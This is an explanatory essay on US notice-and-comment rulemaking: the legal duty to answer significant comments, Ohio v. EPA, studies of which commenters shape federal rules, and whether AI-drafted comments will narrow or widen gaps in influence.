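# AI-drafted comments in notice-and-comment rulemaking and who gains influence from them

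## How notice and comment works and what an agency must answer

Congress writes statutes in broad terms and leaves much of the detail to federal agencies. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) decides how much power plants must cut smog-forming emissions, and the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) decides how taxpayers must report digital asset transactions. These rules bind companies and individuals much as statutes do. Before an agency issues most such rules, it must publish a proposal, take written comments from anyone, and give reasons for the final version. This procedure, called notice-and-comment rulemaking, dates from the Administrative Procedure Act of 1946.

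Anyone may comment, but few people have had the means to write a comment that an agency finds hard to dismiss. A trade association can pay engineers to check the agency's cost estimates and lawyers to look for weaknesses in its legal authority, which a tenant or small farmer usually cannot afford. All of them can now use language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to write long technical prose at almost no cost. This could narrow or widen the influence gap, the difference between groups in how far they can get a rule changed. Much depends on what the law requires an agency to do with a comment.

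### The steps in section 553

*5 U.S.C. § 553* (2023) sets out the procedure. An agency must first publish a notice in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. The notice must name the legal authority for the rule and give either its proposed text or a description of the subjects it covers. Since 2023 it must also link to a plain-language summary of at most 100 words on regulations.gov, the website where most of the larger agencies post proposals and collect comments. The procedure does not apply to some rules, including rules on military and foreign affairs, general statements of policy, and rules for which the agency finds "good cause" to skip it.

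The agency must then let "interested persons" submit "written data, views, or arguments". Section 553 sets no minimum length for the comment period, so the deadline is whatever the notice gives. LDAD's *Public Commenting Tips* (2026), a guide from a lawyers' advocacy group, warns that an agency will not consider a late comment or include it in the rulemaking record. All comments that arrive on time go into the docket, the public file for that rulemaking, along with the proposal and the agency's supporting documents.

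After the comment period closes, staff go through the comments and the agency decides whether to finish, revise or drop the rule. An agency sends a significant rule to a White House office for review before proposing it and again before issuing it, according to *Tax Regulations* (2026), a report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress. The final rule must include a "concise general statement" of its basis and purpose, and the agency must normally publish the rule at least 30 days before it takes effect.

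People harmed by the rule can then sue. A court will strike down a rule it finds "arbitrary" or "capricious", which the Supreme Court reads to mean that the rule is unreasonable or that the agency has not reasonably explained it. The judges review the reasons the agency gave when it issued the rule, using the record it had at that time, so a fact that nobody put into the docket will rarely help anyone in court. They do not hold a new trial on the science or the economics, and they may not substitute their own policy judgement for the agency's.

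### The duty to answer

Section 553 requires agencies to consider comments but does not instruct them to reply. The courts added that requirement, and in *Perez v. Mortgage Bankers Association* (2015) the Supreme Court stated that an agency must "consider and respond to significant comments". Agencies have to respond because an agency that never mentions an objection has a hard time showing that it considered it.

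An agency must answer significant comments, which are those that raise a point that, if right, would call for a change in the rule or its reasoning. For example, if an agency's cost estimate assumes that a filter lasts twenty years, a commenter might send maintenance logs showing that the filters fail after nine. The agency would then have to correct the figure, explain why the logs are unrepresentative, or show that the rule makes sense anyway. It would not have to address a comment that only calls the rule an outrage. The agency does not have to agree with a significant comment, and it may answer a hundred comments at once in a paragraph that begins with "many commenters argued" and gives its reasons for rejecting the argument.

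*DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments sent to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to match them with the replies in final rules. It linked about 18% of all comments to a reply. When each cluster of near-identical comments is counted once, the share with a reply ranges from about 27% to 87%, depending on the agency. These figures are rough. One stage of the matching software did very badly at six agencies, including the Food and Drug Administration and the Department of Energy, where the researchers had few confirmed matches to test it on. Still, the wide range fits the legal rule, because the duty to answer a comment depends on its substance, and some agencies receive far more substantive comments than others.

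### Ohio v. EPA

A Supreme Court case about smog shows how badly one unanswered point can damage a rule. Under the Clean Air Act, each state writes a plan for meeting the national ozone standard, and the plan must also keep the state's emissions from harming air quality in downwind states. If a plan falls short, EPA must impose a federal plan unless the state corrects its own. EPA tightened the standard from 75 to 70 parts per billion in 2015. In 2022 it proposed to reject the plans of more than 20 states and replace them with a single federal plan.

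To set the federal plan's requirements, EPA listed the measures that reduce nitrogen oxides, which help form ozone, and worked out what each typically costs per ton removed. (The opinion as first released mistakenly calls them "nitrous oxide", a different gas.) EPA then estimated how far emissions would fall in each upwind state if plants adopted each measure, and how far ozone would then fall downwind. Beyond a certain cost, further spending improved the air very little. EPA called this point the "knee in the curve" and required plants in every upwind state to adopt the measures up to that cost.

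During the comment period, several commenters pointed out a weakness in EPA's analysis, which covered 23 states together. Many commenters thought EPA had no lawful ground for rejecting the states' own plans, and if courts agreed, those states would drop out of the rule. The Air Stewardship Coalition told EPA that it would then have to "conduct a new assessment and modeling of contribution", and the Portland Cement Association made the same point. States differ in their industries and in the controls their plants already have, so with fewer states the knee of the curve, where further spending starts to bring much smaller gains, might fall at a different cost.

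EPA issued the final plan in 2023 and added a severability provision, which kept the plan in force for the remaining states if any dropped out. It did not explain why the same measures would still be cost-effective with fewer states. Courts meanwhile suspended one rejection after another, until EPA could no longer apply its plan in 12 of the 23 states. Those 12 had accounted for over 70% of the emissions the plan was meant to address.

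In *Ohio v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the U.S. Supreme Court voted 5–4 on June 27, 2024, to block EPA from enforcing the plan against the states and companies that had asked for relief. Justice Neil Gorsuch, writing for the majority, accepted that the severability provision showed EPA had seen the problem, but added that "awareness is not itself an explanation". At oral argument, the government's lawyer had been unable to promise that the analysis for 23 states would give the same result for one. EPA published a fuller explanation after the argument, but the Court wrote that it could not consider it because the Clean Air Act limits judges to what was in the docket on the day the agency issued the rule.

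The decision was only a stay, a temporary order that holds while a lower court hears the full case, and the Court granted it because it thought the challengers would probably win. The majority also conceded that EPA did not have to analyse every possible combination of states.

Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the four dissenters, called the winning theory "underdeveloped". By the majority's account, she read the comments as complaints about differences between individual plants and about the order in which EPA was doing things, and she thought that EPA's method did not appear to depend on the number of states. The underlying disagreement was about how plainly a commenter must raise a point before an agency's failure to answer it becomes a legal defect. The Clean Air Act lets challengers press only objections raised "with reasonable specificity" during the comment period. The majority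 adopted a reading generous to commenters, under which it was enough that EPA had notice of the objection in substance. The dissenters had some reason to complain, because the majority pieced the objection together from passages in several letters, and its best evidence in the Coalition's letter comes from pages more than a dozen apart.

### Why likely plaintiffs write long letters

A company that may end up in court writes its comment both for the agency, which might change the rule, and for a judge, who will otherwise search the docket for the objection and the agency's reply. The company may permanently lose the chance to raise an objection that nobody filed, so it has reason to include every point that could matter and tie each one to a provision, a number or a page of the agency's analysis. The law firm Sidley drew this lesson from *Ohio*, the ozone case, in *U.S. Supreme Court Stays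 EPA Ozone Interstate Transport Rule*, noting that a failure to answer such comments adequately can undo a whole rule. The stakes easily justify the legal fees, since the challengers in *Ohio* estimated that complying while the case ran would cost hundreds of millions of dollars, perhaps billions.

Letters of this kind are technical submissions, which use data, engineering, costs or law to argue about particular provisions. The ozone docket contains real examples of most of their elements.

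- Data that the commenter holds and the agency may lack. The Lower Colorado River Authority, which generates power in Texas, wrote that plants which had already paid for one control had "less to gain" from installing more.
- Cost estimates, or attacks on the agency's own. The Indiana Municipal Power Agency argued that the cost-effectiveness of one measure would vary greatly from plant to plant.
- Engineering and modelling. The Wisconsin Paper Council pointed out that controlling pulp and paper mills would improve downwind ozone by at most 0.0117 parts per billion, about one six-thousandth of the level that the standard allows.
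- Legal argument. Missouri's environmental department wrote that the federal plan was "inextricably linked" to rejections of state plans that it considered unlawful.
- Proposed wording, meaning replacement text for a provision that the agency could adopt as it stands. Agencies do sometimes copy it: Spangher and colleagues found commenters' own phrases in final rules.

A language model can help with some of these far more than with others. It can draft a legal argument or a replacement clause from public material, and it can check an agency's published cost tables for errors. It doesn't have a plant's maintenance logs or other firsthand facts, which have to come from someone who owns the plant or lives beside it.

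An agency has the same duty to answer a comment whoever sends it, but its risk of being sued for failing to answer depends on the sender. If it dismisses a trade association's point, it can expect the association to raise it again in court, whereas a homeowner who makes the same point will seldom have the money to sue. Her comment may still matter in court if a better-funded challenger relies on it. The *Ohio* majority relied on comments without asking whether each challenger had raised the objection itself.

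### Why comments are not votes

Agencies and courts do not treat comments as votes, although many commenters believe they are taking part in a poll and the organisers of letter campaigns often encourage that belief. *Fraudulent Malattributed Comments in Agency Rulemaking*, an article in the *Cardozo Law Review*, quotes one such pitch: "Whoever gets the most letters in wins." The article argues that the right outcome of a rulemaking depends on the law, the facts and the quality of the reasoning, whereas the right outcome of an election is by definition the one most voters chose. Commenters are also a poor sample of the public, because they choose themselves and one person can write many times.

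In 2026 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) proposed that companies report their finances twice a year instead of every quarter. MLex's *US SEC plan to cut company filings met with flood of protests* reports that, according to an accounting professor's tracker, 99.5% of the more than 170,000 letters received by August 8 opposed the idea. The SEC can still adopt the change, because a rulemaking is not a referendum, but it must answer the arguments in those letters. One careful letter about what investors lose between reports could therefore cause it more trouble than all the rest.

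A contributor to the Center for Progressive Reform, a think tank that favours stronger regulation, has argued that agencies should take the public preferences expressed in mass comments more seriously. The Technology Policy Institute's *Does It Matter if Millions of People Send Comments to the FCC?* argues that adding up preferences is a job for Congress, which voters elect, and that expert agencies are badly placed to do it. Current law supports the Institute's position and, on the whole, so does agency practice. Prasad's *Are Agencies Responsive to Mass Comment Campaigns?* summarises research which found that EPA staff reviewed mass campaigns in detail but that the effect on final rules may have been negligible.

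### Mass, computer-generated and falsely attributed comments

In *Managing Mass, Computer-Generated, and Falsely Attributed Comments* (2021), the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal body that advises agencies on procedure, separated three problems that news stories about "fake comments" tend to conflate.

Organisations often generate mass comments by giving their supporters a text to send. EPA's proposed Clean Power Plan, a 2014 rule on carbon emissions from power plants, drew more than 4 million comments. Form letters usually come from real people who agree with them, and the agency's main burden is sorting the letters.

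ACUS defines computer-generated comments as those whose substance comes from software rather than a person. A taxpayer who asks a chatbot for an objection to a proposed tax rule and files the result has sent one. Members of the public told GAO that they use AI to help write their comments to the IRS. Because a model can word the same objection a little differently for each sender, software that looks for duplicates has trouble spotting these comments. The ACUS definition dates from the year before ChatGPT appeared, and it fits badly when a farmer supplies all the facts and a model puts them into paragraphs. "AI-assisted comment" is a better name for the wider group, in which a model wrote or rewrote at least some of the text, whoever provided the content.

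Falsely attributed comments carry the name of someone who did not submit them, or who does not exist. The standard example is the Federal Communications Commission's (FCC) 2017 docket on repealing net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. New York's attorney general counted about eight million submissions under invented identities and one million under stolen ones.

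That docket had all three problems at once, which helps explain why people confuse them, but each can occur without the others. Ten thousand union members who sign the same letter have produced a mass campaign without any software or deceit. An engineer who has a model draft her objections and files them under her own name has sent a computer-generated comment, or at least an AI-assisted one, but has misled nobody. A man who handwrites a letter and signs his neighbour's name has filed a falsely attributed comment without using software or joining a campaign.

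How much harm this does is debatable. The FCC went ahead with its repeal, reasoning that the content of the submissions mattered, not the names on them. Balla et al. (2022), in *Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments*, concluded that such comments were not a crisis "at this time" and knew of no evidence of widespread substantive harm. The *Cardozo* article goes further, arguing that a false vote counts as much as a real one, while a comment is worth only what it contains, whatever name is on it. Both assessments concern form letters and crude bots. The article acknowledges that a comment with invented data would look useful until someone checked it. That exception has grown, because a model can now write a plausible engineering objection with invented figures, and an agency that must answer significant points has to find out whether the figures are real.

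### How many comments agencies receive

*How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026), by two former officials whose government jobs included reading and answering comments, gives the longest-running count. Agencies published about 46,000 rulemaking comments a year on regulations.gov between 2000 and 2007, about 279,000 between 2008 and 2015, and 1.52 million between 2016 and 2025, a 33-fold rise from the first period to the last. A small number of dockets attract enormous organised responses, and Marcum and Paine find that this now happens more often. The rise was not due to agencies opening more dockets.

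The early figures may be unreliable because agencies moved to the site gradually and dated their older files inconsistently. The counts also cover only published comments. The site's separate tally of comments received was unreliable until September 2026 because anyone could inflate it through a question on the form (Marcum and Haddad 2026, *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*). Several agencies, including the FCC and the SEC, run their own comment systems. Spangher and colleagues include those systems, and 25 million of the 42.3 million comments in their collection come from a single docket, the 2017 net neutrality docket.

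None of this growth is good evidence about AI. The sixfold jump between the first two periods came years before the public could use language models, and the mass of net neutrality comments came from form letters and bots. Most rulemakings draw few comments. Even among major FCC rules between 1994 and 2013, the Technology Policy Institute found that only a few drew more than a few thousand. In a docket that size, staff can read everything, and a handful of well-made technical submissions may be most of what the agency has to answer.

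## Who gets federal rules changed

A few technical submissions can dominate a docket, so it matters who sends them. *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006) compared what commenters wanted with what the final rules contained, using almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 rules from 1994 to 2001. Businesses had an important influence on the final rules, and other commenters did not. Business influence also grew as businesses made up a larger share of the commenters.

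Earlier studies had found little sign of such a bias, according to the literature review in Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*. Thirty-odd rules are a small sample, and a match between business comments and final rules doesn't show that the comments caused the changes. Companies may comment only where they expect the agency to give way, and agency staff may have noticed the same problems on their own.

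Industry voices also dominate most rulemakings, and in many of them no citizen or public interest group takes part at all, according to Rossi and Stack (2023) in *Representative Rulemaking*. Cost is an obvious reason. *What Public Comments During Rulemaking Do (and Why)* (Libgober and Rashin, 2023) reports that organised interests can spend hundreds of thousands of dollars on professional comments. It also cites an estimate that about half of all reported lobbying money goes towards influencing how agencies carry out existing laws.

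Whether an agency changes a rule also depends on the type of request. Shapiro's *When Will They Listen?*, a study of rules with a large economic impact, found that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised. They made changes more than half the time when commenters only wanted clearer language, but significantly less often when commenters wanted a different policy. Agencies answered comments on a rule's legal foundation in much more detail than other comments, but rarely changed the policy in response.

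Including data seems to make comments more influential. In a survey that Tran and colleagues cite, 115 former EPA regulators said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard 2026) examined comments that members of Congress sent to the SEC between 2010 and 2022, and found that the SEC responded more to better comments but was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members. Commenting with allies may also help. Maraam Dwidar's research, discussed in the Niskanen Center's *How Bureaucrats Make Good Policy*, found that agencies were especially likely to change rules for coalitions of very different kinds of organisations.

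### Which parts of an EPA rule change

A long proposed rule may contain hundreds of separate obligations, such as an emission limit, a reporting deadline or an exemption for small plants, and the agency can change one and leave the next alone. Most of this research treats the rule as a single unit that moves towards one side or the other. *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) instead follows individual obligations from proposal to final rule.

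Fan and Yao chose 36 EPA rulemakings from 2010 to 2022, favouring those that drew a lot of attention, and collected 70,075 comments on them. A language model helped extract 12,243 obligations from the proposals (seven of the rulemakings yielded none) and matched comments to the obligations they addressed. Other software compared each proposed obligation with the final text to determine whether EPA kept, reworded, substantially modified or dropped it. Fan and Yao checked samples from all three steps by hand, without seeing the software's answers.

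EPA revised 69.0% of the 168 obligations that at least five commenters had addressed, compared with 51.5% of the rest. The gap could reflect responsiveness to comments, but more contentious rulemakings may also both draw more comments and change more for other reasons. Fan and Yao therefore also compared obligations within the same rulemaking, and found that the heavily addressed ones had about 1.5 times the odds of revision. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.83 to 2.87, so the true effect could be slightly lower odds, no difference, or nearly triple the odds.

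EPA revised about 6,300 of the 12,243 obligations, but commenters addressed only 684, so comments can account for at most about a tenth of the revisions. Fan and Yao suggest that White House review, the agency's own technical rethinking, statutory deadlines and the threat of lawsuits explain more of the change than comments do.

This result rests on an incomplete set of comments. More than half of the comments sent to EPA consist only of an attached file, which is how many organisations submit their letters. Fan and Yao recovered the text of 1,634 attachments but could still analyse only about a third of the comments filed in the chosen rulemakings, and organisations were over-represented among the attachments they could not recover. Long industry PDFs probably addressed some of the obligations that seemed to draw no comment. But the missing letters would overturn the finding only if they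 addressed several times as many obligations as the comments that the software could read.

Whether commenters supported or opposed an obligation made no clear difference to whether EPA revised it. EPA revised 62.3% of the obligations with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter, a gap that could easily be chance. Many obligations had both, so the comparison is rough. Still, the result fits the legal position that comments are not votes.

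Fan and Yao also compared organisations with individuals. Organisations sent most of the comments on 87% of the heavily addressed obligations that EPA only reworded, but on 57% of those it changed in substance. This is the least reliable part of the study. Only 15 obligations fell into the reworded group after the hand check, and Fan and Yao had to guess from a comment's title whether an organisation had sent it. Under a stricter method of guessing, organisations sent most of the comments on only 4 of 111 obligations, too few to compare. The difference within single rulemakings was again inconclusive.

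Fan and Yao conclude that the inequality arises before the agency responds to anyone, because only some people have the means to find an obligation, understand what it would do, and contest it in time. For example, how much benzene a woman living beside a refinery breathes may depend on how often the plant must check a monitor, which is set by one sentence in a 200-page proposal. She would have to learn that the proposal exists, find the sentence, see why it matters, and suggest something better before the deadline, while the refinery employs people to do this.

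The study's data are consistent with this account but do not prove it. Fan and Yao's estimate was too imprecise to show whether EPA treats organisations and individuals alike within a rulemaking, and they say they have not disproved capture by organised interests. Evidence about who takes part supports the account more firmly. Rossi and Stack found some rulemakings with no public participation, and Judge-Lord's *Public Pressure* documents that 100 advocacy organisations mobilised over 80% of all public comments from 2005 to 2020, focusing on a small number of rules.

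### What commenters argue about across 44 agencies

A second large study from 2026 had more encouraging results. Spangher and colleagues, the Stanford-led group that collected 42.3 million comments for the *DOCKET* dataset, used language models to split the readable ones into 13.6 million claims, each a single point about a provision. They then sorted the claims by type of commenter and main concern.

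| Commenters | Comments with readable text | Most common concern | Next most common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individuals | about 7.7 million | Environment, 35% | Public health, 20% |
| Advocacy groups | about 287,000 | Environment, 44% | Public health, 11% |
| Industry | about 164,000 | Economic, 63% | Scientific and technical, 15% |
| Expert organisations | about 95,000 | Public health, 29% | Economic, 25% |
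| Government bodies | about 50,000 | Environment, 23% | Economic, 19% |
| Labour unions | about 5,500 | Safety, 39% | Economic, 30% |
| Law firms | about 4,000 | Legal, 67% | Economic, 13% |

Industry and law firms concentrate on a rule's costs and benefits and the agency's legal authority, the two subjects that agencies can least safely neglect. A 1993 executive order requires agencies to weigh the costs and benefits of significant rules, and the White House checks that they have done so. Courts strike down rules that go beyond an agency's legal authority. Individuals send far more comments but spread them over many concerns, few of which the agency must include in its cost-benefit analysis or defend in court.

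Groups raise different concerns partly because they comment on different rules. To account for this, Spangher and colleagues compared groups within 292 dockets where at least two kinds of commenter had each made several claims. On a scale where zero means an identical mix of concerns, the average distance between two groups was 0.18 in the same docket and 0.42 when the claims came from different dockets. So even when a union and a trade association comment on the same proposal, they tend to raise different problems.

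Spangher and colleagues also dispute the belief that low-quality comments swamp the process. They classed about 30% of comments as technical, based on features such as addressing specific provisions or citing statutes, but nearly one in ten of those from individuals. Individuals wrote more than nine-tenths of all comments, so the 30% must come from a selection that gives organisations more weight. Because individuals have sent millions of comments, even nearly one in ten amounts to a large number of technical comments.

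Spangher and colleagues found that, among the comments that drew a reply, agencies agreed with 25%, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. In most of the other cases, agencies acknowledged the point without taking a side, or their position was unclear. To see whether comments changed the rules' text, the researchers examined 1,000 cases in which a comment matched a provision that the agency had changed or added. When the agency had changed an existing provision, it adopted the commenter's wording in 10.8% of cases and met the concern in its own words in another 11.8%. When it had added a provision, the figures were 26% and 32%. A human reviewer who checked cases of borrowed wording confirmed 80% of them.

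In one of the clearest cases, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) proposed in 2021 to restrict a block of airspace intermittently on weekdays. A commenter objected that the block would be active on fewer than 36 days a year, so temporary flight restrictions would be enough and would disrupt other pilots less. The FAA's final rule capped use at 36 days a year but kept the restricted area the commenter had opposed. Borrowed wording shows that someone at the agency read the comment closely, but it doesn't show that the commenter got the outcome they wanted.

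### Why the two studies seem to disagree

The Stanford figures look better for commenters mainly because they cover only the changes that comments dealt with. Suppose an agency changes 50 of a proposal's 100 provisions. Comments deal with five of those 50, and the agency uses a commenter's phrase in one of the five. Spangher and colleagues would look only at the five and correctly report that commenters' wording got into the rule 20% of the time. Fan and Yao would look at all 50 and correctly report that 90% of the changes had nothing to do with any comment.

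The matching software may further bias the Stanford figures because it looks for comments and final provisions that resemble each other, so a comment the agency echoed is more likely to enter the sample than one it ignored. The two studies also cover different agencies, with Fan and Yao looking only at EPA and Spangher and colleagues pooling many agencies that regulate in very different ways. Their adoption rates combine all kinds of commenters, so they can't show whether a union's phrase gets into a rule as often as a trade association's.

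Estimates of how much rules change vary widely. Spangher and colleagues found that 57% of proposed provisions survived into the final rule. Andrew Leahey, writing in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Notice & Comment* blog in 2026, put the figure at one-third. Fan and Yao classed fewer than 2% of obligations as dropped. The estimates differ largely because they depend on whether the software counts a provision as the same one after it moves to another section and half its words change. When Fan and Yao required a surviving obligation to stay in the same section, the share of obligations that EPA had "modified" rose from 27.4% to 61.8%. Any claim about how much comments change rules should therefore state its method.

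Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) examined 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023 and tracked whether the binding text changed where an agency cited a comment. Tran and colleagues and Fan and Yao both report that roughly two-thirds of the citations came with no such change. The remaining third is close to the 36% of answered comments with which agencies fully or partly agreed in the Stanford data. The two studies measure different things, but a commenter who gets a reply can apparently expect the agency to reject the comment or merely acknowledge it about two-thirds of the time.

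Love also found that agencies often cite comments they end up rejecting, particularly those from well-resourced groups. He argues that agencies do this to build a record that will hold up in court while they keep control of the policy. This complicates studies that measure influence by citations, including Kinnard's on the SEC. An agency may quote a trade association at length because it fears a lawsuit, then do what it had already planned. Even so, a group that makes an agency spend time building a defence has some power over it, though less than its share of the citations suggests.

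### Information capture

In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (2010), the law professor Wendy Wagner explains how this kind of power could arise. She uses "information capture" to mean influence gained by supplying more technical material than an agency or rival groups can handle. Regulatory capture usually means that officials come to serve the industry they oversee, but under information capture even honest and independent officials can lose control of the rule.

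Agencies must respond to significant comments, so staff have to spend time on every technical objection, whether or not it is any good. Nothing in the procedure penalizes long submissions. A well-resourced actor can therefore send hundreds of pages of modelling, cost studies and legal argument, and the agency has to work through them all because missing one point might get the rule struck down. Smaller groups have to work through the same material and need their own engineers to answer an industry's engineering claims, so many give up. The agency then receives detailed argument from one side only, and it may soften the rule in advance to avoid a fight.

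Parts of this account are well supported. *Beyond Notice-and-Comment* (Holm and Goodwin, 2025) describes research that found a "huge gap" between individuals, who tend to send mass comments with little new information, and organised interests, whose massive submissions seem designed for "packing the record" ahead of a lawsuit. Spangher and colleagues go too far in believing that their own data confirm Wagner's theory at scale. Their evidence is that industry and law firms argue in the economic and legal terms that agencies have to address, but Wagner's theory is about quantity and overload. The table of concerns shows only what each group talks about, and a group could devote 63% of its claims to costs in a two-page letter.

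Tran and colleagues tested directly for information capture and found little support for the claim that public comments alone produce it. They used language models to extract every source cited in 2,664 substantive comments from 40 federal dockets related to AI. For comments of the same length, businesses offered less evidence than other groups. Universities, governments and civil society organisations cited significantly more research and law.

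This is useful evidence against the assumption that industry always brings the most science, but it barely tests Wagner's central claim. She worries that some participants send much more than others, and holding length constant removes that difference. The study also counts citations, which miss the unpublished cost and engineering data that are often a company's most valuable evidence. Tran and colleagues left out reports that commenters attached as supplements. Many of the dockets were requests for information, in which an agency is still collecting ideas and has no binding text for a company to oppose. The letters may look quite different when an agency proposes a costly emissions limit.

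Citing more sources doesn't make a comment more trustworthy. Tran and colleagues mention a study of tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters did on sources that were not peer reviewed or that had conflicts of interest. In their own data, commenters of every type cited themselves, and a small cluster of organisations produced more than half of the self-citations.

### The case for heeding lay comments

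Most commenters are private individuals, and they write mostly about what ought to happen. Nina Mendelson, a law professor at the University of Michigan, argues in *Rulemaking, Democracy, and Torrents of E-Mail* (Mendelson, 2011) that agencies are wrong to set such comments aside, because Congress asks agencies to make value judgements. For example, EPA must set air standards that protect public health with "an adequate margin of safety". Scientists can estimate how many people will fall ill at a given level of pollution, but deciding how many is too many is a value judgement, and unelected officials have no special claim to make it.

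Mendelson reasons that if agencies make choices of this kind, comments about values are relevant, yet agencies appear to discount them even when they arrive in large numbers. About 670,000 people commented on whether to list the polar bear as a threatened species. In 2003 the FCC received more than a million comments on relaxing its limits on media ownership, and 99.9% opposed the change, but the agency kept to its position. Mendelson proposes that a large body of opinion on a question of value should at least prompt the agency to investigate and deliberate further, though she does not want agencies to count comments as votes. If agencies are unwilling to deliberate further, she thinks, they should say openly that public participation serves only a limited purpose.

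The second half of Mendelson's proposal is easier to accept than the first. Commenters are self-selected, and organisations usually choose the subject for them. Judge-Lord's finding about the 100 advocacy organisations means that an agency listening to mass comments is largely listening to the groups that run campaigns. But his research also supports Mendelson, because most of those groups are public interest organisations. Business campaigns disguised as popular movements are rare and appear almost exclusively in reply to a large public interest campaign. Mass comments therefore tend to come from the side with fewer lawyers. They also tend to come from one political side, since most commenters supported the Obama administration's draft policies and opposed those of the first Trump administration.

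Mass comment campaigns may help less than their size suggests, even when an agency pays attention to them. In a companion chapter, *Policy Influence*, Judge-Lord reports that coalitions did better when they brought in more members of Congress, but legislators sided disproportionately with coalitions led by business or other private interests, which run few mass campaigns.

### Meetings before the proposal

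The studies of comments miss influence on a rule before it is proposed, because they compare the proposed rule with the final one. By the time an agency publishes a proposal, it has chosen an approach, estimated the costs and, for a significant rule, taken the text through White House review. Section 553 of the Administrative Procedure Act governs the process from the notice onwards. Before that, agency staff may gather information from whomever they like, in meetings and phone calls, and the Act does not require them to invite the other side.

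Interest groups use this stage to try to get a problem, an exemption or a favoured solution into the draft, or to try to persuade the agency to drop a subject altogether. If the agency drops the subject, the public never sees a proposal to comment on.

Early access to an agency gives more influence over a rule than a good comment letter does later. Courts require a final rule to be a logical outgrowth of the proposal, so an agency that accepts a substantially different idea from a commenter may have to publish a new notice and take comments again. This gives the agency a strong reason to keep the basic design and make its concessions in the details. Some agencies hold workshops or ask for information before they write a proposal, but these efforts tend to be unsystematic, and because they are open to anyone, they mostly attract people who already follow the agency's work.

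Lobbying before a rule is proposed also distorts measurements of influence. A company that gets its exemption into the draft has no reason to ask for a change, so a study of the comment period will record it as satisfied but not influential, or leave it out. Yackee and Yackee's figures may therefore understate the influence of business. The EPA audit has the same problem, and Fan and Yao acknowledge that they observe only the comment channel.

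Groups can also lobby after the comment period, when the White House's Office of Management and Budget reviews the final text. Haeder and Yackee (2015), in *Influence and the Administrative Process*, studied more than 1,500 rules that went through this review and found that lobbying during it was associated with changes to the rule. Rules were more likely to change when only business groups lobbied, but the study found no such pattern when only public interest groups did.

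A better letter doesn't help a commenter in either place, because both depend on knowing whom to call and having a reason to be taken seriously. The written comment is the one channel open to everybody. Hart-Curran and Kranz (2026), in *Evading Notice and Comment in the Second Trump Administration*, report that the administration has curtailed public participation in rulemaking in "broad and novel ways" over the past year, many of them in environmental regulation, as it tries to deregulate quickly. When an agency skips the comment period, a trade association that already meets agency staff can still make its case, but the woman beside the refinery probably cannot.

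## Why cheaper drafting could narrow the gap and why it could widen it

Of all the work that goes into a good comment, language models have made the writing almost free and the reading much easier.

Some people expect cheaper drafting to narrow the influence gap. They argue that groups without money stay silent because reading and drafting cost too much, that models cut this cost, and that agencies judge comments by their content, not their author. Others expect the gap to widen, arguing that the scarce resources in rulemaking are private data, specialists, contacts and the ability to sue, and that models multiply the output of those who already have them. Agency staff have limited time, so more long letters from some commenters leave less attention for the rest.

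### Cost and silence

When comments were still filed on paper, companies commented on 96% of the EPA's significant hazardous waste rules from 1989 to 1991, trade associations on 80%, and individuals on only about 40%, according to *Citizen Participation in Rulemaking* (Coglianese 2006). Most of the individuals' letters were very short, while business submissions sometimes ran to hundreds of pages. One would expect this pattern if time and money decided who takes part.

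We would also expect this pattern if most people weren't interested. Reformers once had similar hopes for online filing, and Coglianese examined the results. The political scientists Steven Balla and Benjamin Daniels had compared more than 450 Department of Transportation rules from before and after the department put its dockets online. The median rule drew 12 comments before and 13 after. The average rose from 162 to 628, but only because of two unusual rules. Coglianese concludes that the main barriers to commenting are cognitive and motivational. Newcomers need considerable technical knowledge to follow a proposal, and the internet also gave people easier access to many activities they enjoy more.

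Online filing, however, did little more than spare people from mailing their comments. They still had to read the proposal and work out what to write, and language models help with both. Farina and Newhart (2013) show in *Rulemaking 2.0* how much reading that can mean. They ran Regulation Room, a Cornell University website that hosted public discussions of live federal proposals. One 2011 proposal, to replace the paper logs of driving hours in most commercial vehicles with electronic recorders, was 95 manuscript pages long and written at a late-college reading level or above. Its cost analysis added more than 170 pages. Two linked proposals on mortgage servicing came to 773 pages.

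The recorder rule also shows that people with a lot at stake may still say nothing. More than eight million drivers would have had to use the devices or risk losing their licences, and many small owners were convinced that the cost would drive them out of business. But the department expected few comments from them and little detail. Drivers did give detail on Regulation Room, which offered shorter explanations and human moderators. They wrote that being paid by the mile at large carriers and waiting for long periods without pay at loading docks pushed people to drive too long.

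Farina and Newhart name three barriers for such people: they don't hear about the proposal, they don't know how commenting works, and the documents overwhelm them. A model is very good at helping someone through a long document, and it can explain how to comment to anyone who thinks to ask, but it can't help a driver who never hears of the rule. *Rulemaking vs. Democracy* (2012), an article from the same project, calls the hope that technology alone will bring useful participation "magical thinking". The effort of drafting does keep some people silent, but mainly those who already know about a rule and care about it.

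### Cheap wording and useful content

Brookings' *Robotic rulemaking*, an essay from ChatGPT's early months, gives the hypothetical example of someone who asks a chatbot for a comment in favour of a fireworks rule "because fireworks can be traumatic for little kids and pets" and gets back a clear, organised one. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) recommends that agencies themselves publish AI-written explanations beside each proposal, offer an accompanying chatbot, and help people put their views into a form officials will use.

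The agency surely already knew what was in the fireworks comment. A model can make a comment with little substance look substantial, but research on job applications suggests that this doesn't help people much. *Signaling in the Age of AI* (Cui, Dias and Ye, 2025) studied Freelancer.com, where people bid for short jobs. In April 2023 the site gave some members a button that wrote a cover letter. Letters written with the tool matched the job post more closely, by 1.31 standard deviations, and people whose earlier letters were the least tailored improved the most. Access to the tool seemed to raise the chance of hearing back from an employer by 5.2%, but that result did not hold up under further checks. *Labor market signals* (2026) also found that weaker applicants' letters improved the most, but these applicants got no more interviews, because the improvement was mostly in the standard parts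 of the letter, which matter least to recruiters.

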